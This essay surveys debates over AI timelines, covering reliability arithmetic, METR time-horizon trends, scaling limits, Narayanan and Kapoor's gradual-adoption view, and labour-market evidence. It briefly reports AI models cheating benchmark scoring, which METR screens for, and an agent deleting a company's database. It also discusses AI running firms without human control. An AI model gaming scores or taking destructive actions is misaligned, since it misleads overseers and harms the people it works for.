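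Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also pointed out that the companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that they would have little reason to teach these skills one by one if a human-like learner were close. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since a company that expected such a learner in three years could still make money from Excel skills in the meantime. His other observation is harder to answer. According to a summary on the site 2ooks, he wrote that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted.

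### From usually right to almost always right

Part of the gap between impressive and useful is arithmetic. Suppose that a task has n steps, that all of them must succeed, and that the system gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

probability of finishing the task = pⁿ

| Success per step | Success on a 50-step task | Steps at which success falls to one half |
|---|---|---|
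| 90 percent | 0.5 percent | 7 |
| 99 percent | 61 percent | 69 |
| 99.9 percent | 95 percent | 693 |
| 99.99 percent | 99.5 percent | 6,931 |

A system that is right 99 times in 100 sounds dependable, but it fails at two in five of the 50-step tasks.

Karpathy ran into this problem while working on self-driving cars at Tesla. He described it as "a march of nines", a phrase highlighted by a commenter in the online discussion *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has the first nine. Getting to 99 percent takes the same amount of work again, as does each nine after that. In about five years at Tesla, his team got through two or three nines.

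In the table, each extra nine makes the feasible task ten times as long, so the march of nines does not necessarily imply slow progress. Constant effort per nine would produce exponential growth in task length, which is also what METR measures. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, which takes 23 months if the time horizon doubles every seven months and 13 months if it doubles every four. Tesla took 20 to 30 months per nine, so Karpathy's experience roughly matches METR's older trend. The disagreement is about how many nines a job requires.

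Many jobs require reliability of 99 percent or higher. In the simple model, the tasks a system completes 99 percent of the time are only one sixty-ninth as long as those it completes half the time. A system with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would therefore have a 99 percent horizon of about 14 minutes. Raising the 99 percent horizon to 16 hours would take about six more doublings, or about two years if the horizon doubles every four months and three and a half years if it doubles every seven.

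The formula makes the 80 percent horizon about three times shorter than the 50 percent one, but METR measured a gap of four to six times in real systems. One reason is that failures aren't spread evenly across tasks. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, reports METR's rule of thumb that a system always completes about a third of the tasks at its 50 percent horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest (Wiblin, 2026).

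The main reply is that agents can detect and correct their mistakes. Patel made this point against the pessimists in his 2025 essay, after watching models abandon unproductive lines of reasoning. If an agent errs on 1 percent of steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors, its effective error rate is 0.1 percent, and its success rate on the 50-step task rises from 61 to 95 percent without any improvement in the underlying model's accuracy.

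Correction works only if something reveals the error. A program crash is obvious immediately, but a misclassified business expense may go unnoticed until the tax authority questions it. Repeated attempts have the same limitation. Suppose, following METR's rule of thumb, that a system always completes the first third of tasks, completes the middle third half the time, and never completes the last third. With a perfect judge to pick out successes, three attempts at every task would raise the overall success rate from 50 to about 63 percent. Unlimited attempts would raise it only to 67 percent.

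Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 soon tested both arguments. Within weeks, tens of thousands of programmers were reporting that they could hand it whole projects. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made any progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. More data and computing power had made mistakes at each step rare enough that delegating a well-specified task was finally faster than doing it oneself. This is strong evidence against the idea that agents needed a new kind of learning to be useful.

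Karpathy was among those who changed their minds about whether coding agents were useful. In December 2025 he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin overstates the change when he describes it as a complete reversal. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, published about three months after the podcast, Karpathy still advised people to watch the models "like a hawk". He said they made wrong assumptions, built on them without checking, and did not ask for clarification when they needed it. These faults are still good reasons not to leave an intern unsupervised, and self-correction misses faults of this kind.

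### Methods beyond scaling

How far can more computing power go? Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. This corresponds to a power law:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Doubling the compute reduces the error by about 3 percent. At the twelvefold annual growth in effective compute that Todd estimated, halving the error would take about five and a half years. The formula does not predict how capable the resulting systems would be. The last millionfold increase in compute brought very large gains in what models can do, so a small fall in error can matter a lot.

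*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever divides recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research from 2026. On this account, the field again needs new ideas, which nobody can schedule the way a company schedules the construction of a data centre.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, proposes that the missing idea is a world model, which predicts the state of the world after an action rather than the next piece of text, as a language model does. A robot with a world model could simulate several ways of moving a full cup of coffee and choose one that doesn't spill it. In a talk given while he was at Meta and transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun also called for lasting memory, planning and reasoning. His own design, the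 Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns abstract representations by observing the world, without trying to predict every detail of what it sees.

LeCun has not softened his position. Brown University (2026) reported a spring lecture in which he called the expectation that language models would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS." French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reported that at the RAISE Summit that summer, he conceded that language models could write code and pass the bar exam but called them "completely useless, essentially" on real signals such as video or readings from industrial sensors. He attributed the absence of domestic robots and fully self-driving cars to this weakness.

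LeCun's claim about the physical world is his strongest, because a model trained mainly on text gets little direct data about it. His broader claim that language models cannot reason or plan is much harder to defend now that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. He also has a commercial interest, since he has raised over $1 billion for a company developing an alternative to language models, although the heads of language-model companies have the opposite interest. His own timeline is not especially long either. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and that it could take much longer.

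Current systems may be unable to invent their own successors, which would be a more serious problem for the short-window view. O'Neill distinguished research towards a measurable goal from research in which nobody can state the goal beforehand, and gave GPT as an example of the second kind. DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games when Alec Radford of OpenAI chose to train a model to predict the next word in large amounts of text. O'Neill doubted that optimisation alone produces such a leap. Karpathy's account of the field's history supports O'Neill, since Karpathy called its years of work on games a misstep. An automated researcher set to work in 2014 might have built excellent Atari-playing systems without developing a language model.

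Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, reaches a similar position from a more optimistic starting point. He accepts that AI will be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years. That will make experiments much easier, but in his view it will not make the resulting models "dramatically different in nature".

### Why Patel changed his mind

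In August, Patel (2026) argued in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that continual learning would upset safety rules that assume a company finishes training a model before releasing it. Early in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 was plausible.

Progress in mathematics strongly influenced Patel's view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Ord had observed that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel agreed but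 drew the opposite conclusion, because AI had solved the problem without those abilities.

He then argued that AI research needs them even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, and a proof is often valuable for the ideas it leads to. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, which it can measure. Patel's example was the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Its main component, attention, was already in use before the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A tireless system that knows the whole literature might find many such combinations of existing methods. He took METR's assessment of Anthropic as a sign that this had started.

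None of this required current models to learn on the job. In late November Patel said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor. He now expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and he expects the resulting systems to have the missing abilities. He once treated continual learning as an obstacle that would hold everything up until the 2030s, but he now treats it as a task for AI researchers, human or artificial.

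The argument needs measurements that capture the missing abilities. One critic told him that defining a good measure is most of the work. He suggested several, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. He also cited a study he had commissioned, which found that better data explained more of the recent progress in the first stage of training than better model designs did. Most of the improvements in data came from filtering it and generating artificial text, which machine-learning researchers do without expertise in other subjects.

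Ord rejects the underlying assumption that AI research is just hill-climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that raise a score. The podcast episode *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (August 2026) includes this assumption among 14 common mistakes. Patel is right if the next advance resembles the transformer, a combination of known parts with a measurable benefit. If it resembles GPT, faster experiments may only perfect the current approach. Tadepalli argues that even a successful automated researcher might have to wait for computing power or for data from other fields.

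### What would count against the multi-year view

The argument from learning would no longer hold if an AI employee, without special training for the job, improved over six months as much as a person given the same feedback. In 2025, Patel expected plenty of warning before this happened, because companies would release an early, broken version first. On reliability, useful evidence would be AI completing long tasks 99 percent of the time in work where no automatic check exposes mistakes. An increase in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 50 percent of the time is much weaker evidence of reliability.

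To help settle whether AI needs new methods, Sarma and colleagues would look at systems that cost $10 billion or more to train. If these systems can handle unfamiliar problems, work out causes and complete long projects, the case that scaling is enough becomes much stronger. They also propose that planners revise the assumptions behind long timelines when AI can finish software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or when it does more than half of AI research. An AI system that invented a better successor to the transformer would weaken O'Neill's argument even more.

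Erdil told Patel that he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Success at games would count against the multi-year view if the system learned each game in a few hours, as people do, but would show little about learning on the job if it took millions of practice rounds.

The record so far should make people who hold this view less confident about naming obstacles. The programmer geohot had expected progress to level off because the training data was mediocre. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (2026), he calls that expectation "dumb" in retrospect, now that models write small blocks of code better than he does. In the view's favor, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described in the September discussion a cycle in which each new model astonishes people and then, after some use, seems dull. He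 thought the cycle might repeat more often than people expect, yet he estimated that AI would be better than top experts at all computer-based work in only three or four years.

### Broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) thinks it is a mistake to choose a side when people this well informed disagree by decades. He recommends spreading one's probability over a wide range of dates, which rules out both confidence in 2027 and confidence that nothing decisive will happen before 2040. The disagreement is itself a reason for a wide range, since anyone with a narrow one must explain why so many capable people who have seen the same facts are wrong. Another reason is that forecasts have been unstable. Forethought's version of *Broad Timelines* includes a graph in which the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years until AGI to about five, within five years.

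A median alone doesn't show how widely a forecast is spread. Suppose that at the end of 2026 two forecasters both give even odds of transformative AI by the end of 2035. One puts 80 percent of the probability between 2033 and 2038, and the other puts the same share between 2029 and 2059. If both use a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of late dates, the first gives almost no chance of arrival by the end of 2029 or after 2050. The second gives about a 14 percent chance of arrival by the end of 2029 and a 16 percent chance of arrival after 2050.

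If transformative AI had not arrived by the end of 2035 and the two forecasters had learned nothing else, the first would move the median to 2037 and the second to 2044. Patel, who also called timelines lognormal in 2025, attributed the long tail to the same limits on computing power that Todd described.

Ord concludes that plans should include both protection against early arrival and work that is useful only if AI takes longer. A comment on *Broad Timelines* on the forum LessWrong accepts the wide distribution but argues that most people should concentrate on short timelines. The commenter's main doubt is about work to improve the long-run future, which might achieve more with more time. The choice between these views depends on how much the effort would matter in each case as well as on the probabilities. A 14 percent chance of arrival by 2029 could deserve half of someone's effort if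 that effort would matter about six times as much in the early case, but very little if nothing useful could be ready by then.

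## The gradual view: change at the speed of adoption

On the gradual view, most of the work of transforming an economy comes after an AI capability exists and takes place outside the company that built it. What AI companies will build and when is the main uncertainty on the short-window and multi-year views, but on this view it matters less than it seems to. The best-known statement of the gradual view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

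"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, puts AI in the same category as electricity and the internet. They expect it to matter on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They use the word "normal" to reject the picture of AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, whose arrival would decide the future by itself. They expect the transformation to take decades and people to stay in control of AI.

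Narayanan and Kapoor offer "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Combining the three makes the view harder to test, because they also recommend some of the slowness they predict. They describe what they think is the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it. They consider a world with AI far more advanced than today's but decline to look beyond it. They point out that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

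### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to a changed economy into four stages, adapting a framework that scholars developed for earlier technologies. Narayanan illustrated the stages with software engineering in a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

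| Stage | Example from software | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Better language models | Some abilities improve only with feedback from real use |
| Applications | Coding agents | Products have to be reliable and work with existing systems |
| Early adoption | Programmers try the agents and learn to supervise them | Safety concerns, regulation and habit |
| Adaptation | Each team has software tailored to it, perhaps written in-house | Organisations, jobs and laws change slowly |

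The example of adaptation is speculative. Narayanan thinks adaptation takes decades and has not really begun, even in software. He bases the estimate on earlier technologies, especially electricity, which brought factory owners little gain until they had redesigned their factories around it.

The limit on methods is the most surprising of the four, since laboratories seem free to improve their models as fast as they can. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, explains it by comparing AlphaZero, a game-playing program, with self-driving cars. AlphaZero needed about three hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars have taken about two decades, because each version has to be driven in real traffic before engineers can learn what to fix. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher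 Ajeya Cotra attributes this delay partly to the time it takes to collect the data and partly to people's reluctance to be guinea pigs while the system still has bugs.

AI tools built without such feedback can fail in use. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Much of the knowledge AI would need for other jobs is secret or unwritten, such as how a particular office does things. To go beyond what humans already know, AI may have to run experiments on people or institutions, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies should not let the number of such experiments grow quickly.

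People who hold the short-window view can answer that AI research is more like chess than driving, since a company can run most of it on its own computers. They may add that the general skills an AI gains from this research will help it learn other jobs with little feedback. If they are right, the limit on methods would apply to medicine or law but would not prevent the automation of AI research.

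### Why a milestone in the laboratory isn't enough

Narayanan and Kapoor's (2025) central claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* is that AI brings benefits and does harm when people deploy it, and that a long chain of events separates the development of a capability from its deployment. Many of the limits on what AI can do, such as hospital procedures and laws on who may give legal advice, lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

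In the keynote, Narayanan agrees with people who say that artificial general intelligence is already here, if the term means AI capable of transforming the economy. He argues that today's models could do that without further improvement once people have made them reliable enough, connected them to existing systems, supplied them with each profession's unwritten knowledge and revised the regulations that forbid their use. He expects this to take a couple of decades. Because he thinks no future release will suddenly produce the economic gains, he rejects the idea that the first country to reach some level of capability will collect the rewards.

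The argument for gradual change is strongest for barriers such as regulation, which no model release changes, and weaker for unreliability, which depends partly on the model. The rapid uptake of Claude Opus 4.5 among programmers suggests that a single release can lower that second barrier.

### Why AI did not replace software engineers

In 2026, Narayanan also argued that there is a gap at each step in people's reasoning from today's coding agents to an intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in AI capability driven by AI's own research. The steps, in order, are delegating tasks, automating them, automating whole processes, speeding up progress, achieving recursive self-improvement and setting off the explosion.

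Someone who delegates a task still checks the result. To automate the task, she must be able to stop checking, which requires reliability as well as capability. Narayanan's team measured reliability separately, in four parts: whether an agent gives consistent results, whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings, whether it can tell if it has succeeded, and whether its failures are recoverable. In the team's tests of models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

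Two agents with the same benchmark score can differ in how much work they can safely automate, because one may be more consistent. Suppose both score 70 percent, but one always succeeds at the same 70 percent of tasks, while the other has a 70 percent chance of success at every task. If a business needs each task done correctly five times in a row, the consistent agent manages it for 70 percent of the tasks and the erratic one for about 17 percent (0.7⁵). The business could safely automate part of its work with the consistent agent but would have to supervise everything the erratic one did. None of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined measured this difference.

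He thinks an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling high-stakes tasks. A supervised agent can still be very useful, and some unpredictability helps in creative work. But this limit makes AI mainly a technology for collaboration, at least until agents become more reliable.

Automating a task is also different from automating the process that contains it. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) compares software engineering to a sandwich. At the top, engineers decide what to build by working out what customers need and turning it into a specification. In the middle, they write and debug the code. At the bottom, they deliver the product, which includes testing it, connecting it to other systems, maintaining it and answering for it when it fails. AI has compressed the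 middle, which was perhaps a third of the work. In the studies the paper cites, developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding.

Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases. Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. If coding is a third of the work, becomes eight times as fast and nothing else changes, then

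output = 1 / (2/3 + (1/3)/8) ≈ 1.4 times as much

Even instant coding would multiply output by only 1.5. The match is rough, because writing eight times as many lines is not the same as coding eight times as fast, and a release may contain more than it used to. The formula also assumes that engineers cannot make up for slow decisions by writing more code. Kwa's estimate of labour uplift at Anthropic allowed for some such substitution. On his assumptions about coding, the sandwich arithmetic would give an uplift of 1.8 instead of 2.8.

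Several companies have nevertheless said that AI let them cut staff. Narayanan and Kapoor looked into these announcements and found another explanation each time. Block, a financial technology company, cited AI when it laid off 4,000 people in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap also cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April, after an activist investor had demanded savings. About 150 of those jobs were in its augmented reality division, which would be odd if coding agents were the cause. When the press linked 3,000 job cuts at Intuit to AI, the chief executive denied any connection.

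Similarly, in a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 percent had done so because of AI they were already using. New York State asks companies to tick a box on their notices of mass layoffs if AI played a part. By late May 2026, one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. However, companies report this themselves and may prefer to leave the box empty.

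AI may still have affected employment. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that layoffs are a poor measure of its effect, since a company can avoid the cost of dismissing people by hiring fewer. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that the number of software engineers in the United States was still growing, but by about three percentage points a year less than it would have without AI. Over three years, that would leave roughly 9 percent fewer jobs than otherwise. The study does not count the self-employed, so part of the slower growth may reflect engineers starting businesses.

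Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for engineers may even rise. If each engineer produces 40 percent more, the number of jobs stays the same when customers want 40 percent more software, and people have bought far more software as it got cheaper. This argument depends on the outer layers still needing engineers. They concede that AI will take over more decisions, but they expect human work to move to harder ones, since a decision that any company can delegate to AI gives none of them an advantage. Their argument about delivery relies partly on AI being unreliable, which may be temporary, and partly on law and social norms that keep a person accountable. Only the legal and social part would still hold if AI tested and understood its code better than the engineers did.

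### From faster research to an intelligence explosion

The small rise in releases shows that automating more of a process doesn't always speed up progress in proportion. Narayanan adds that the purpose of science includes human understanding, so a machine that turned problems directly into solutions would not have automated science. This is a good reason to expect new jobs for people who work to understand AI's results. The need for human understanding is less of an obstacle for AI companies, which, as Patel argued, mainly want measurable gains.

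Faster progress still falls short of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to its models and works faster as a result. But it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for a system that can design and develop its successor entirely by itself, and says, "We are not there yet".

Narayanan thinks even that definition covers a wide range. At one end, a language model proposes many small changes to a design, tests them automatically and keeps those that work. He calls this a glorified version of hyperparameter search, the automated search for the best settings that researchers have used for years. At the other end, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas now improve AI. A company that had achieved only the modest version could truthfully announce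 that its AI had built its own successor.

Narayanan expects the next few years to bring something closer to the modest version, because AI is much better at tasks with checkable results. Self-improvement could greatly increase models' speed and efficiency, which a computer can measure. He doubts that it would soon make them creative, since nobody has a clear test of creativity to train them on. He suggests that people improve their mental picture of a problem while they work on it, and return the next day better able to solve it. Current models can't do this, and as far as he can tell, research on continual learning is mostly about preventing them from forgetting. He presents these ideas as hypotheses that need testing.

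His team has begun to test them by giving agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that human researchers have already solved in an unpublished paper. The agents cannot look up the answer, and the researchers can judge the results after months of thinking about the problem. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents early evidence from two case studies. According to Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced. The team plans to repeat the tests regularly because two case studies are few and stronger models may do better. The results are compatible with METR's assessment of Anthropic if most of the acceleration comes from work whose results are easy to measure.

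Results in mathematics have since made it harder to separate checkable work from creative work. In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, except perhaps in a few narrow areas. By the end of November, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams recounts. A computer can check a finished proof, so these successes fit Narayanan's claim about where AI does well. But finding such a proof takes ideas that nobody can grade one by one. Training on checkable goals may therefore produce some of the creativity he expected to be out of reach.

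The last gap lies between recursive self-improvement and superintelligence. Narayanan treats recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as separate dimensions of progress, none of which implies another. He compares them to the islands of Hawaii, which a sailor can call by one name from far away but must tell apart when approaching. If a superintelligence proposed a cure for cancer, the cure would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. A superintelligence also couldn't forecast the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow until they make the forecast useless. He believes that a surprising number of tasks have such limits and that people are already close to them.

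In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions of this kind. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

The weather example does not show how common such limits are. Nobody can forecast next year's storms, but an AI could transform engineering or warfare without doing so. *Lab vs. Life* raises another difficulty, which is that millions of copies of an excellent thinker, working at computer speed, might change the world even if none of them surpassed the best humans. Narayanan answers that people will use AI too. He thinks learning and tools limit human performance far more than biology does, so the relevant contest is between AI acting alone and people working with AI. In his view, people can win that contest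 if they choose not to let AI act alone in ways that threaten their control.

### How the position has changed

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected fast-takeoff scenarios and called the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. That September, they maintained that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan was more guarded in the July 2026 keynote, where he said the framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He still argued that self-improvement in a laboratory would not suddenly put everyone out of work. Even this partial concession leaves less to argue about in principle, because someone on the short-window side can accept his account of AI so far and disagree only about whether a discontinuity is near and how much it would change.

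On 10 November 2026, the day the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts, Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani announced a non-profit organisation to study these questions. They called it the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, or STABL. Kapoor and colleagues base it on four theses:

1. Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits.
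2. The speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will.
3. Existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform.
4. Managing the risks takes many defences, of which making AI systems do what people intend is only one, and the most neglected is society's resilience.

Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two groups. The first, whom they call technological determinists, expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. The second treat present institutions as fixed and want technology to fit them. When a determinist predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, someone in the second group replies that clinical trials take years, and the conversation often stops there. Kapoor and colleagues want to then ask how to make trials faster, perhaps by testing some drugs in computer simulations.

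This agenda could shorten the delays that the gradual view predicts. If reformers speed up trials and rewrite regulations, AI will transform medicine sooner than we would expect from past technologies. The founders also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement to get early warning of its effects.

### Could AI do the adapting itself?

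The main objection to the gradual view is that AI may remove the barriers to its own adoption. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings around electric motors because a motor cannot learn how a factory works. A sufficiently capable AI could read a company's files, ask the staff questions and fit itself into the existing jobs. *Lab vs. Life* adds that slow organisations might not set the pace. New firms built around AI, or countries with few rules, could adopt AI at once and take business from everyone else, as Uber did from taxi companies. In the extreme case, AI would run the firms itself, with no human staff who needed to adapt.

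Narayanan and Kapoor reply partly by predicting that companies will avoid AI they can't control. Companies have strong commercial reasons to do so, because its mistakes are expensive and can bring legal liability and public backlash. They argue that when an agent deletes a company's database, the story spreads because such carelessness is unusual, and other companies learn from it. They admit that nobody has good data on how often people let AI do high-stakes work with little supervision, and call this one of the most critical gaps in knowledge.

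The rest of their reply is about what societies should allow. Narayanan says a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people is already dystopian, even if the AI has good intentions, because it would harm human dignity and democratic government. He wants law and politics to prevent it and expects this to be hard.

While AI is unreliable, the market restrains careless firms with little help from regulation. If AI becomes reliable enough to run a firm well, the commercial reasons for keeping people in charge weaken, and the gradual view then depends mostly on regulation. Even if a country required its firms to stay under human control, they would still face competition from foreign firms that did not. *Lab vs. Life* similarly concludes that the forecast depends on a prediction that no fast path leads to AI general and intelligent enough to behave unlike earlier technologies,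 and on people choosing to resist the temptation to take humans out of the loop.

### A sceptic's case for taking the short window seriously

Dan Williams, who interviewed Narayanan for his podcast, counts him among the "responsible" sceptics. He means people who accept that AI is improving rapidly and doubt only what the short-window camp infers from that. They do not dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete or assume that human abilities depend on something a machine could never reproduce.

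One reason he doubts the short-window camp, even before looking at the details, is that it predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years, and such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

Yet Williams also criticises people who stop there. The camp includes pioneers of the field and forecasters with impressive records, as well as people who profit from AI, and it extrapolates from trends that have so far continued. He knows of no sceptical argument that refutes its case. He therefore thinks even people who share his doubts must allow that the camp may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

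## Whether AI capabilities are accelerating on tests and in real work

People on the short-window side mostly extrapolate trends from tests, above all METR's time-horizon series. AI has improved faster on these tests since 2024 than before. But in late 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on AI agents used in their own research, and those agents fail at much shorter tasks than one would expect from the tests.

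### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures how long tasks take professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long instead of two and a half.

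Each AI model attempts every task six times, with software that lets it use tools. METR looks for runs in which the model cheated the scoring, and people review the suspicious runs. After this review, METR fits the success curve and uses it to calculate the horizons.

METR doesn't publish time horizons at 99 percent reliability because its tasks can't measure them reliably. METR (2026) estimated that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1 percent of the tasks. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98 percent, so every model would have a 99 percent horizon of zero.

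The human times are uncertain too, particularly for tasks that nobody finished, where METR relies on estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post by ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor raises or lowers the whole trend line but does not change its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR's stronger contractors did the harder tasks, METR has underestimated how long those tasks take a typical professional, and the true growth is faster than the published figure.

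Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the early growth in horizons was less impressive than it looked. This can't explain the fast growth since OpenAI's o3, whose horizon was already well past 30 minutes.

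### From seven-month to four-month doublings

In March 2025, METR reported a seven-month doubling time and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, though it had only six data points for that period. By August, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, compared with 210 days historically.

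In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which added long tasks and removed flawed ones. It re-estimated horizons for 14 of the 33 models in the original series, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. The long-run doubling time barely changed, but the trend for recent models was much steeper. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the earlier seven-month doubling trend.

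The post's author expected this pace to be temporary. Companies had sped up progress by putting more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, and once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of that power, they could no longer increase its share so quickly. The author predicted a slowdown in 2026 and a return to seven-month doublings in 2027.

METR's update of 20 November 2026 (Kinniment et al.) showed no sign of it. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* a doubling time of 3.6 months and says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If horizons had doubled every seven months since o3 came out in April 2025, they would have reached only about 12 hours by then.

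| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | Kwa and colleagues |
| August 2025 | 2025 only | 4.4 months | Greenblatt |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 6.4 months | METR |
| January 2026 | 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | *METR Time Horizons* |
| January 2026 | 2025 only | 3 months | *METR Time Horizons* |
| November 2026 | Recent leading models | 3.6 months | Faisal |

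Progress sped up around 2024, but the table shows no sign of further acceleration since then. On METR's logarithmic chart, a constant doubling time of 3.6 months is a straight line, steeper than before, whereas a feedback loop in AI research should eventually bend the line upwards. A statistical reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months if growth is steady, but found that other growth curves also fit the data. METR's chart alone is therefore not enough evidence to predict that horizons will shoot upwards in 2027.

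### Why the newest models are hard to measure

The fitted curve depends on where a model starts to fail, so if a model passes nearly every task, a few failures on the longest ones determine the result. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current doubling time, that interval covers about 13 months of progress.

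The longest tasks also have the least reliable human times. Paying several professionals to spend a week each on one task is expensive, and in Time Horizon 1.1 METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks. The other 26 rely on estimates, and errors in these bias the results. Some tasks are at the top of the range only because METR overestimated their length, so a model that solves them gets credit for longer work than it did. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) guessed that correcting for this might cut the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, though it couldn't rule out anything from zero to 60 percent. The same errors push 80 percent horizons down.

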